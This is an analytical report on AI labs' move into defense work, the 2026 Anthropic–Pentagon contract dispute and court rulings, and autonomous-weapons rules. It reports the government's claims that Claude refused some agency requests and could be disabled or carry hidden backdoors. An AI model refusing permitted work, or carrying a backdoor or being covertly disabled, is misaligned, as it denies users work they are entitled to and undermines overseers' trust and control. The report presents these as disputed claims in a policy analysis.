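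One of the new investments fits poorly with the theory that the war in Ukraine caused the turn to defense. Y Combinator, the startup incubator, backed its first weapons company in August 2024, two and a half years into the war. The company, Ares Industries, wanted to build cheap anti-ship missiles for a possible war with China over Taiwan.

The Bulletin found a steep rise in AI companies' defense lobbying. The rise shows that these companies wanted Pentagon business and helps explain how they got it, but it doesn't explain why they wanted it, because a company hires lobbyists after deciding what it wants. The Bulletin's count also includes long-established contractors, so it is weak evidence about the labs.

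### Trump, Gaza and the attack in Jordan

The Trump administration can't have started the labs' turn to defense. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their rules while Joe Biden was president, and Meta announced its exception the day before the 2024 election. Executives might have been preparing for a Trump victory by then, but that doesn't explain OpenAI's change in January 2024.

The administration did much to speed up the labs' turn to defense afterward. It signed the 2025 agreements with four labs and gave the whole military access to chatbots. In September 2025, Meta's *Strengthening US National Security by Making Llama Available to Key Allies* (2025) both endorsed the administration's AI Action Plan and offered the company's models to more allied governments.

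Political donations may have affected which labs the administration liked. In a leaked memo from the 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, Amodei suggested that officials disliked Anthropic partly because it hadn't donated to Trump. According to the entertainment site Attack of the Fanboy, he contrasted this with OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who with his wife had given $25 million to a pro-Trump political committee. Amodei was angry and fighting both the Pentagon and OpenAI, so his view of their motives deserves some skepticism. If he is right, the donations help explain who won favor in 2026, but they can't explain a change of policy two years earlier.

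The war in Gaza began in October 2023, only three months before OpenAI deleted its ban on military use, so its timing fits better than that of the war in Ukraine. It also gave armies another example of AI used in targeting. But it made military AI more controversial among the labs' staff and critics, and a company hoping to reassure its engineers would have been unlikely to mention it. Google's military work for Israel had also started before the war. Fang notes that in 2021 the company agreed to Project Nimbus, a cloud contract for the Israeli government that worried some of its employees.

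The attack on American troops in Jordan is a better candidate for the cause of one deal, OpenAI's agreement with Anduril in December 2024. On January 28 of that year, a drone hit a US base in Jordan and killed three soldiers. NextGenDefense gives the attack as background to the agreement, along with sightings of unidentified drones near British bases that host American forces. The attack came 18 days after OpenAI had deleted its ban, so it can't have caused the deletion. But it could easily have shaped what OpenAI agreed to build, and it made the deal easier to defend as a way to protect troops. Altman told staff he was proud to help protect "the people who risk their lives to keep our families and our country safe."

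The war in Ukraine and the drone attack in Jordan aren't entirely separate causes, because the Pentagon learned from both that cheap drones are dangerous. But the deaths of American soldiers in Jordan would have made the Pentagon worry about drones even if Russia had not invaded Ukraine.

### Why published accounts rank the causes differently

Frenkel's article lists a changing political climate first, then competition with China, then the wars in Ukraine and Gaza. In her radio interview on the same subject, she listed Ukraine first. The order is clearly not a careful ranking, so it isn't reliable evidence of which cause mattered most.

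Her article also says that the two wars "pushed the Pentagon to begin modernizing America's weapons arsenal," but "begin" is too strong. The Bulletin's history goes back to a 1993 dinner at which the Pentagon told contractors to expect deep cuts, and it emphasizes 2015, when Defense Secretary Ashton Carter went to Stanford to win back technology companies. Later that year Congress made other transaction agreements much more useful by letting successful prototypes go straight into production. The department signed about 1,700 of these agreements in 2019 and 7,400 in 2024. The Bulletin concentrates on money, personal connections and buying rules, and mentions Ukraine only in passing.

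According to Fang, apps and social media had become crowded, so investors looked for growth in the defense budget. He quotes Peter Thiel, a founder of Palantir, wondering in 2018 whether the big ideas in consumer internet had all been tried. In his account, Ukraine was where startups could test products that investors already wanted to fund.

Defense executives tend to describe the change as other people finally agreeing with them. Alex Karp told Palantir's shareholders in 2025 that some in Silicon Valley had "turned a corner and begun following our lead." His colleague Shyam Sankar blamed slow procurement and warned about China in a widely read 2024 essay. Christian Brose of Anduril had made a similar case in a 2020 book about a possible war with China. All three were saying much the same thing before the invasion, so the war in Ukraine can't be the source of their views, though it surely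 won them a bigger audience.

The accounts disagree partly because they cover different companies. Frenkel covers companies ranging from Google to a maker of electric seagliders, and the war was important for many of them. The Bulletin mainly explains how companies gained access to the Pentagon, and Fang explains where venture capital went. None of them set out to explain why OpenAI deleted the words "military and warfare" from its usage policy in January 2024.

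### Drone makers, Palantir and the labs

For companies that make small attack drones and interceptors, the war was probably the largest cause of growth. It made Ukraine a customer that buys drones by the million, and it led other armies to start buying them. Skydio, a Californian drone maker, took three years to get its first contract to supply the US Army, but less than a month to get a new one in 2025. Companies with larger and more expensive products, such as Anduril, grew more because of the Pentagon's worries about China.

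Palantir had been selling to intelligence agencies and militaries since the 2000s, so the war did not cause its turn to defense. The company gave Ukraine its product for free and benefited through other customers. It could demonstrate its software in the war in a way no competitor could match, which probably led NATO to buy it. Without the war, Palantir would most likely have had a similar business that grew more slowly, especially in Europe.

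The American frontier labs probably turned to defense mainly because their models became useful to armies at a time when their leaders wanted Washington's goodwill and believed, or found it helpful to say, that democracies had to beat China. The war had a smaller effect. It enlarged the defense companies the labs later worked with and probably made some engineers more comfortable with defense work. If Russia hadn't invaded, OpenAI would very likely still have dropped its general ban on military use by the end of 2025, and perhaps on almost the same day.

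European governments are arming mainly against Russia, so the war is a much more plausible explanation for Mistral's work with Helsing than for OpenAI's move into defense.

### What would settle it

The best evidence would be the drafts and messages behind OpenAI's change of January 10, 2024, which would show when the work started, who asked for it and which customers were waiting. If the discussion was about DARPA and American agencies, Ukraine was at most part of the background. If executives were sharing reports from the front, or the company regretted turning down a request from Kyiv, the war was a much more important cause than this section suggests. Similar records from Anthropic's first talks with Palantir would show whether Palantir used its work in Ukraine to persuade the lab.

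The Pentagon contracts that The Intercept obtained can't show whether the war caused the labs' turn to defense, since a contract records what the parties agreed to, not why they wanted it. Former employees could explain why, and a survey asking people who worked at the labs in 2023 what made them accept military work, or quit over it, would be cheap to run. But after three years of hearing about both Ukraine and China, many may no longer remember which concern came first.

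## Why did Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out, and what did other labs accept?

Anthropic and the Pentagon fell out over a contract clause that would let the Pentagon use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose. The Pentagon sought this right from the fall of 2025. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal weapons that act without human control. OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted the clause, though OpenAI and Google added wording on the same two subjects.

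In March 2026 the Pentagon labeled Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. This legal finding lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own systems and those of its contractors. By late September one court had struck down the label under one law, and another court had upheld it under the other.

### From praise to an ultimatum

The best account of the breakdown is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), in which Judge Rita Lin set out the undisputed facts. The relationship was good until late 2025. The Pentagon had vetted Anthropic for 18 months and cleared it for Top Secret work, and government customers had given only positive feedback on Claude's performance. The military's version of the usage policy allowed even offensive cyber operations, and it had always included the two limits.

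The dispute began when Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's chatbot website. Officials told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses." Anthropic's Dario Amodei and the Pentagon's Emil Michael then spent three months exchanging emails and draft language. In a memo on January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised to replace "utopian idealism" with "hard-nosed realism" and ordered officials to put "any lawful use" into every contract for AI services.

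Claude's use in a real operation added to the tension. In early January American forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. The Wall Street Journal reported in February that the military had used Claude in the raid through Palantir, but Claude's role is still not public. Michael later told the court that an Anthropic executive, talking to a software vendor, had questioned Claude's use in an operation. Michael named neither the operation nor the vendor, but press reports linked the remark to the Venezuela raid and Palantir.

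The remark is weak evidence against Anthropic. As Lin noted, the record doesn't show whether the executive doubted that Claude could do the job, doubted that the operation was legal, or had some other concern. Michael didn't identify anything Anthropic had done to stop Claude from being used, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection to the use. Still, an officer who heard that a supplier was asking questions about a raid might reasonably have wondered how it would respond to the next one.

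Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable," but said other suppliers had never raised them. He set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. If Anthropic refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply things it needs. Amodei pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was a danger to national security and the second that it was essential to it. He refused the terms on February 26.

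At 3:47 p.m. on February 27, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the supply chain label and added that no contractor, supplier or partner of the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic." Taken literally, this would have forced Amazon to choose between selling cloud computing to the Pentagon and selling businesses access to Claude.

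The next day the United States began the bombing campaign against Iran in which Claude reportedly proposed targets through Maven. Fox News reported that the US military had confirmed using "advanced AI tools" in the conflict, with people making the final decisions. Trump's order included a phase-out period, so the military could still use Claude, but its use in Iran suggests that the Pentagon couldn't quickly do without a product it had just called a security risk.

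Michael also kept negotiating. On March 4, the day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, he wrote to Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

### Anthropic's case for its two limits

Anthropic argued that surveillance law hasn't kept up with AI. Amodei gave the example of data the government can already buy without a warrant, such as records of Americans' movements and web browsing. Records that reveal little individually can, when combined, show where someone lives, works and worships, and whom they see.

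Labor currently limits how many people an agency can profile from purchased data. Suppose an agency buys location records for 100,000 people, and an analyst needs four hours to profile each one. Profiling everyone would take about 200 years of full-time work. With enough computing power, a language model could do it in days. This might all be legal, in which case a contract allowing "any lawful use" would not prevent it.

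Anthropic's objection on weapons was mainly about reliability. Amodei wrote that fully autonomous weapons may prove critical to national defense, but frontier models weren't reliable enough to run them. He offered to work with the Pentagon on improving them, but said it hadn't accepted.

The argument depends on whether someone catches a model's mistakes. A model that correctly identifies military trucks 99% of the time can be very useful to an analyst who checks its output. But if it directs weapons at 1,000 vehicles and nobody checks, about ten of them won't be military trucks.

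Anthropic also argued that the limits barely hindered the military, and Amodei said that, to his knowledge, they had never slowed the armed forces' use of Claude. This is plausible for weapons, because a frontier model on a server is too slow to steer a drone. It might become less true if the military wanted a model to assign targets to a hundred drones at once. But if the limits hindered the military so little, the Pentagon could have accepted them as easily as Anthropic could have dropped them. The dispute was therefore probably more about who should set limits than about any planned use of Claude.

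### The Pentagon's case against supplier limits

The Pentagon argued that a supplier shouldn't decide how the armed forces operate. In this view, Congress passes the laws that govern war and voters choose the president who commands the military, but nobody elected Amodei. A truck manufacturer doesn't choose which roads the Army drives on. If each of four labs wrote its own definition of "surveillance," officers would have to follow four sets of private rules in addition to the law.

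Vague limits are a particular problem in an emergency. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on December 4, 2025, that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of the limits. If 200 drones were approaching a base at night, the commander might want a model to assign interceptors without waiting for a person to approve each shot. This may or may not count as "lethal autonomous warfare," since most of the targets would have nobody aboard, and the commander should not have to call Anthropic to find out.

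This was the Pentagon's best argument, and Anthropic had only a partial answer. The company couldn't have stopped the commander, because it can't see the military's prompts and can't alter or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The limits existed only in the contract, but a careful officer might still hesitate at the wrong moment to avoid breaking it.

Thayer (2026), who works for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank allied with Trump, put the argument in terms of "operational uncertainty" in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a supplier of critical software can't reserve control over lawful military uses.

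The Pentagon's reasoning is a good argument for changing suppliers, which Amodei accepted it could do and repeatedly offered to help with. The same reasoning is a much weaker argument for telling every defense contractor to stop dealing with Anthropic, or for treating a disagreement over terms as a threat of sabotage.

### What OpenAI, xAI and Google accepted

On the evening of February 27, hours after Trump's order, OpenAI announced an agreement to put its models on classified networks. The published contract language allows the Pentagon to use the models for "all lawful purposes." It bars them from independently directing autonomous weapons, but only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Pentagon policy doesn't require a person to approve every strike, so this prohibits much less than it first appears to. If the Pentagon changed its policy, the contract could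 prohibit even less.

The original surveillance clause also mostly listed laws the Pentagon already had to follow. Critics noticed that the government could still lawfully buy data on Americans and analyze it. On March 2 OpenAI's Sam Altman conceded that the rushed deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy" and announced an amendment. Under the new text, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S ..." The ban includes deliberate tracking with commercially purchased data, the example Amodei had given. Altman added that intelligence agencies within the Pentagon, such as the National Security Agency, would need a further contract change before using the models.

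OpenAI ended up with a surveillance limit fairly close to the one Anthropic had wanted. The remaining gap comes from the words "intentionally" and "deliberate." If an agency searches a city's phone records for one foreign spy and a model profiles thousands of residents along the way, the agency could argue that it never meant to monitor them.

OpenAI also relied on safeguards outside the contract's wording. It runs the models in the cloud with its own safety software and involves some of its security-cleared staff. In his leaked memo, dated February 27, Amodei called the "safety layer" that OpenAI and the Pentagon had reportedly agreed on "safety theater." He had just lost the Pentagon's business to OpenAI, so he was not a neutral judge. Outsiders can't easily check either view, because the contracts that The Intercept later obtained were heavily redacted.

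xAI had settled before the deadline. Axios reported on February 23 that the company had accepted the "all lawful use" standard for running Grok on classified systems. With no general ban on military use to drop, it gave up very little.

Google took longer to agree, and hundreds of its employees objected. In April The Information reported that the company had signed a classified agreement for "any lawful government purpose." According to the reported text, the models shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but Google has no right to veto lawful government decisions. The agreement therefore describes how Google hopes the Pentagon will use the models but leaves the decision to the Pentagon.

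| Company | Permitted uses | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (refused by the Pentagon) | Most lawful uses | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare |
| OpenAI | "All lawful purposes" | No intentional domestic surveillance (added March 2) | No independent direction where law or policy requires human control |
| xAI (as reported) | "All lawful use" | No separate limit reported | No separate limit reported |
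| Google (as reported) | "Any lawful government purpose" | Shouldn't be used for mass surveillance | Shouldn't be used without appropriate human oversight |

On May 1 the Pentagon announced a larger group of suppliers for its classified networks. The group included OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Nvidia and SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, but not Anthropic. The agreements were for "lawful operational use."

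It is still odd that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's amendment on surveillance three days after punishing Anthropic for insisting on a similar limit. Part of the explanation is that OpenAI tied its limits to existing law, while Anthropic wanted limits that would hold even where the law allowed more. But Michael's email of March 4 suggests that the remaining differences with Anthropic were small too. Personal and political hostility probably also mattered. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in his announcement, and Hegseth accused it of arrogance and betrayal in his.

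### One company, two designations

Anthropic sued in two courts on March 9 because the Pentagon had used two laws. Hickey (2026), in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*, explains that the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 sends challenges directly to the federal appeals court in Washington (the D.C. Circuit). The older law, Section 3252 of the code that governs the military, has no such rule, so Anthropic challenged the designation made under it in Lin's court in San Francisco, along with Trump's order and Hegseth's post.

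| | Section 3252 | 2018 Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Whose sabotage or interference counts | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Federal district court, San Francisco | D.C. Circuit |
| First ruling | Blocked on March 26 | Left in force on April 8 |
| Main ruling | Unlawful, August 27 | Lawful by 2–1, September 25 |

Lawfare found only one earlier case, from September 2025, in which the government had publicly used either of the two laws. Amodei said the government had never before applied the label to an American company.

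Michael gave the Pentagon's official reasons in a four-page memo dated March 2. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behavior during a war, that the model might contain hidden biases or "backdoors," and that the company had become hostile in the press. Anthropic responded with evidence that it has no access to models once the military has installed them. It also can't update them like ordinary software. To change Claude's behavior, it would have to supply a new model, which the Pentagon and outside cloud companies would test before anyone used it.

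The government then changed its argument. On March 17, Michael told the court that Anthropic might well shut Claude off before or during an operation. A week later, he described only the risk that a future version might already have been tampered with when it arrived. That risk is real, and testing can miss a well-hidden flaw. But as Lin observed, it exists with every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other company's.

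### Why Lin ruled for Anthropic

Lin found that the designation didn't fit the law. Section 3252 covers the risk that an adversary will sabotage or subvert a system, and Congress was worried about threats such as malicious code hidden in components. Anthropic had openly refused to sign a contract. In Lin's view, a supplier doesn't become a potential adversary by asking questions or stubbornly insisting on terms.

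She also found serious procedural errors. The law requires the secretary to consider milder measures and explain to Congress why they wouldn't work, but Hegseth's letters to the committees didn't discuss such measures. Pentagon rules require a risk assessment from the undersecretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, while negotiating with the company he was assessing, and finished it one business day after Hegseth had announced the result.

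The government's lawyers conceded that no law authorized Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings with Anthropic, but argued that the post announcing it had no legal effect.

Lin's most contested finding was that the government had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She relied on the officials' words. Hegseth had attacked the company's "rhetoric" and "virtue-signaling," and Michael had written in a memo that its conduct in the press was a reason the risk had grown. Anthropic had worked under the same two limits for about two years without anyone calling it dangerous, and the threats began only after the disagreement became public.

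### Why the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon

The D.C. Circuit was more sympathetic to the government from the start. In April it refused to suspend the second designation while the case continued. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box," and Judge Gregory Katsas worried that it "might not work in ways the government wants it to work." But Judge Karen Henderson thought Hegseth had gone much too far (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

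The three judges split the same way in the D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Katsas wrote for himself and Rao that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding a national security risk. *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (Stanciuc, 2026) summarizes their reasons. The restrictions Anthropic builds into Claude had more than once stopped the model from doing what government users asked. The two sides had also disagreed about whether the contract allowed Claude's use in an ongoing overseas operation. The majority concluded that weighing such risks was a job for the president and the secretary of war.

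The wording of the laws partly explains the split. The 2018 act covers interference by "any person," so the Pentagon didn't have to show that Anthropic resembled a hostile power. That wording covers a company that trains its model to refuse certain tasks more easily than the law in Lin's case does.

The two courts also saw the refusals differently. In San Francisco, the government's lawyers kept raising an incident at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, where the ordinary commercial version of Claude had refused some of the agency's prompts. Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem, and Lin considered it a minor fault in a different product. The majority's concern is still reasonable as a matter of engineering, because an officer who needs an answer and gets a refusal cannot use the tool, whatever the reason. The same concern applies to other labs' models.

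The courts contradicted each other most directly on free speech. The D.C. Circuit found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term it considered essential, not because of the company's views on regulating AI. Hegseth's ultimatum of February 24 supports this finding. He told Anthropic it could avoid the label by accepting the clause, and he didn't ask Amodei to stop giving interviews.

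The same ultimatum weakens the claim that Anthropic was a security risk. If Pentagon officials had feared that the company would tamper with its models, a new contract wouldn't have reassured them. The evidence fits a simpler explanation, that officials used the security-risk label to gain leverage in a negotiation and then to punish Anthropic for refusing. Whether the 2018 act permits that is harder to judge than whether officials sincerely feared sabotage.

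Henderson dissented. According to the Clearinghouse summary, she argued that Anthropic met the act's definition of a supply chain risk, but that was the majority's position, so the summary is almost certainly missing a "not."

Most outside groups that filed briefs in the D.C. Circuit sided with Anthropic. They included 149 former judges, retired military officers, civil liberties groups, Catholic theologians, and employees of OpenAI and Google acting on their own behalf. Thayer filed the only outside brief listed for the government. The support from rivals' employees suggests that people at other labs thought the same thing could happen to their companies.

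### What the label cost, and where the case stands

Anthropic told Lin that the full set of measures could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars." That was far more than its Pentagon agreement could have paid, so nearly all of the feared loss would have come from other customers. More than 100 business customers told the company they were worried about the measures. One partner with a multimillion-dollar contract replaced Claude with a competing model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

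Anthropic's estimate of billions in losses assumed that the courts would let all of the government's measures stand. The actual loss was probably much smaller. Lin's injunction in March stopped the government from enforcing Trump's order and the commercial ban, and the government's lawyers later pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen.

After the two main rulings, Anthropic could sell to civilian agencies, and defense contractors could use Claude in work unrelated to the military. The Pentagon could still exclude Claude from its own systems and from its contractors' work on them. In early September, before the D.C. Circuit ruled, Michael had already written on X that the company remained a supply chain risk (Milwaukee Sun's *Pentagon still considers Anthropic a supply chain risk, official says*).

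On October 13 Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), a post on a small AI news site, Anthropic argues that the majority gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive. It also argues that Hegseth did not give it the notice and chance to respond that the 2018 act requires. The majority had found that Anthropic received prompt notice and a fair chance to contest the decision.

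Lawyers who follow the case have criticized the ruling on similar grounds. In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) objects that the majority relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, even though Congress's words describe a different kind of threat. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit's Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) warns that contractors can no longer be sure what counts as a supply chain risk. CCIA is a technology trade group that had backed Anthropic in court, but its concern is understandable. For example, a navigation software company that refuses a contract term might now wonder whether it risks losing one contract or all its military business.

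The petition was still undecided in late November. Morse expected the full court to take the case because it had reversed rulings in favor of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Three cases are a small sample, and appeals courts grant very few such petitions. If the full court declines, Anthropic could ask the Supreme Court to decide whether the government punished it for its speech or for refusing to sign.

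## How has the war affected the rules on autonomous weapons?

The war in Ukraine has changed how armies use autonomous weapons much more than it has changed the rules on them. No treaty deals specifically with these weapons. The United States and Russia were among the states that blocked talks on such a treaty in December 2021, two months before the invasion, and again in November 2026. The Pentagon is rewriting its own policy, but the war doesn't seem to be the main reason.

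### What the law of war already requires

The law of armed conflict applies to autonomous weapons as it does to any others. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians, take feasible precautions, and call off an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain.

These duties fall on people. Suppose an officer sends a Hornet, the attack drone that can choose its own target if it loses its link, to search a road for 40 minutes. She can't know which truck it will hit, so she has to judge the attack in advance, based on who uses the road at that hour and how often the software mistakes a civilian truck for a military one. The attack may be easy to justify on a supply road at night but unlawful at noon, when the road is full of buses.

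Ukraine and Russia are also parties to a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions that requires them to check whether a new weapon would be lawful. The United States never joined it, but the Pentagon reviews weapons under its own policy. None of these rules specifies how long a drone may search for a target or how many mistakes it may make.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon issued its policy on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, in 2012 and revised it in January 2023. The policy doesn't ban autonomous weapons or, contrary to what many people think, require a human in the loop, as CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* explains. Under the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), weapons must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." The officer with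 the Hornet might meet this requirement by choosing the road, the type of target and the 40 minutes.

The firmer requirements concern testing and approval. Developers must test hardware and software under realistic conditions. Senior officials review a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins and again before troops receive it, according to Breaking Defense (2023). The reviews don't apply to laboratory research or early experiments, and the deputy secretary can waive either review "in cases of urgent military need." Some weapons are exempt, including supervised systems that defend a base against a sudden or overwhelming attack. An interceptor like the Merops could be exempt if an operator watches it and can stop it.

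The directive also excludes munitions that an operator guides by hand, such as wire-guided ones, so a fiber-optic drone with a pilot presumably falls outside it. More importantly, it excludes autonomous systems that aren't weapons, so software that proposes targets, such as the Maven Smart System, can influence thousands of strikes without going through the weapons review. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole AI-enabled kill chain as a weapon system. This would subject targeting software to that review, but the Pentagon would then have to separate programs that choose targets from those that only draw maps.

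Outsiders can't tell how strictly the Pentagon applies the directive. Months after the 2023 revision, officials repeatedly refused to discuss which weapons had gone through review, as DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported.

The Pentagon revised its directive on autonomous weapons 11 months into the war, but the war had little to do with the revision. Pentagon rules call for updating old directives after about ten years, and officials had praised this one's basic approach before they revised it. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the 2012 version, called the revision the first major update since then in *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. Human Rights Watch (2023), which wanted much tougher rules, found that the new text "revises, but does not radically change" the old one.

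### The order to rewrite it

On June 5, 2026, President Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security. The memorandum, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update the directive and ordered a review every year after that.

The instructions could support either looser or tighter rules. The memorandum calls for agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment," but also for AI that is reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed." Nobody can monitor or correct a Hornet that has lost its link, so a strict reading would rule out the feature that makes it useful under jamming. The words "as needed" leave room for a looser reading. The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment," and it puts more emphasis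 on the chain of command.

It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or what any new text changed. In the week the deadline expired, *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, still urged the Pentagon to build human control into the weapons instead of only redefining them.

Others had asked for different changes. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favored tightening the directive's existing definitions because people disagree about what "autonomous weapons" means. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned against shorter testing and weaker human judgment in a letter published by his office. He linked the memorandum's phrase about removing barriers directly to the directive. The phrase is part of a general policy on adopting AI, but the updated directive has to be consistent with that policy,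 so his concern is reasonable.

Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026) argued in March that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January memo had "apparently removed" the main protection, the requirement for appropriate human judgment. That probably overstates the memo's legal effect. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the memo as implying that the department would reassess its earlier restraints, and Trump's order to update the directive in June suggests that the 2023 text was still in force.

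Ukraine had at most an indirect influence on the rewrite of the rules. The Pentagon's Emil Michael cited lessons from Iran when he told senators that the rules needed updating. NSPM-11 doesn't mention Ukraine or Russia, but it criticizes competitors for using autonomous technology "with little regard for appropriate human oversight," which could well describe Russia's drones or China's plans.

### What the talks in Geneva decided

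The main international talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. States have discussed them there since 2014. They decide by consensus, so a single government can block a new protocol.

The convention's latest review conference ended on November 21, 2026. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that opposition from major military powers, including the United States and Russia, prevented the 128 member states from opening treaty negotiations. The states instead gave a group of government experts two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an international instrument. They will not decide whether it will be binding until it has been drafted.

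This goes slightly further than the group's previous task, which was to formulate elements of an instrument. Now it has to write the instrument itself. Julien Thöni, the Swiss ambassador who presided, called the result a "significant step forward." Campaigners had hoped for much more. The UN secretary-general and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had jointly asked for a binding treaty by 2026. Three days before the conference ended, the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons* (2026) again urged states to act immediately to preserve "meaningful human control" over the use of force.

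The United States and Russia both resisted a treaty. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covers autonomous weapons, citing its own earlier paper on balancing humanitarian concerns with defense interests. The lack of a ban benefits both the Russian and Ukrainian armies.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They argued that the laws of war were not designed for automated targeting. The campaign Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

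The UN General Assembly decides by vote, so it can't be blocked in the same way, but its resolutions aren't binding. It adopted its first on autonomous weapons in December 2023 by 152 votes to 4, with the United States in favor and Russia against. A second passed a year later by 166 to 3 and led to consultations in New York open to every state. In late 2025 the United States joined Russia in voting against a third. The war was almost four years old by then, so the change of administration in Washington is a likelier explanation for the American switch than the war.

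### Summits, declarations and a British proposal

Governments have also made voluntary commitments outside the UN. The Netherlands and South Korea started a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). At the first, in The Hague in February 2023, the United States and China both endorsed a general call for responsible use. China did not endorse the more detailed document that about 60 countries supported in Seoul in 2024. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China was among them.

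The United States presented its own political declaration on military AI at the Hague summit. More than 50 countries have since endorsed it, including Ukraine but not Russia or China. Its signatories promise to test military AI, have senior officials oversee the riskiest uses, and be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration resembles Directive 3000.09, so the United States was mostly asking other countries to adopt practices that the Pentagon already had.

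Ukraine's endorsement of the voluntary declaration fits its official position that people, not machines, decide on strikes. Ukraine was not among the seven states leading the push for a treaty. Its army is short of soldiers and faces constant jamming, which gives it a reason to prefer the declaration to a treaty.

Even governments that agree on human control describe it differently. The Cove, a professional-development website of the Australian Army, compares several of the standards.

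| Who | Standard |
|---|---|
| United States, 2023 | "Appropriate levels of human judgment" |
| Britain, 2024 | "Appropriate human oversight" |
| NATO, 2021, revised 2024 | "Appropriate levels of judgment and care," with clear human responsibility |
| 42 states at the UN talks, 2025 | "Meaningful human control" |

The officer who chose the Hornet's road and search time could claim to meet the first three standards. It is much more doubtful that she has "meaningful human control" after the link fails, since she can no longer stop the drone. But the 42 states could decide that narrow limits set in advance are enough. Britain has used both "oversight" and "meaningful human control" in its documents, which suggests that the choice of term matters less than how a government applies it.

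On November 30, 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference ended, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Britain plans to use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The proposal covers AI in general, and Burnham warned about AI that improves itself without human direction. The United States, Russia and China all belong to the G20, so Britain will face some of the same governments that resisted a treaty in Geneva. They might more readily accept a statement on human control that leaves "control" undefined.

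### Has Ukraine made a ban less likely?

Supporters of autonomous weapons can point to Ukraine as a sympathetic user, since it is defending itself against a larger army that jams its drones. Few friendly governments would ask it to give up software that helps its soldiers survive. At the Seoul summit, South Korea's defense minister compared a Ukrainian drone equipped with AI to David's slingshot, though he also called military AI a double-edged sword. Some of Ukraine's allies now buy AI-guided drones or want to train models on Ukrainian battlefield data, so they would lose more from a ban than they would have in 2021.

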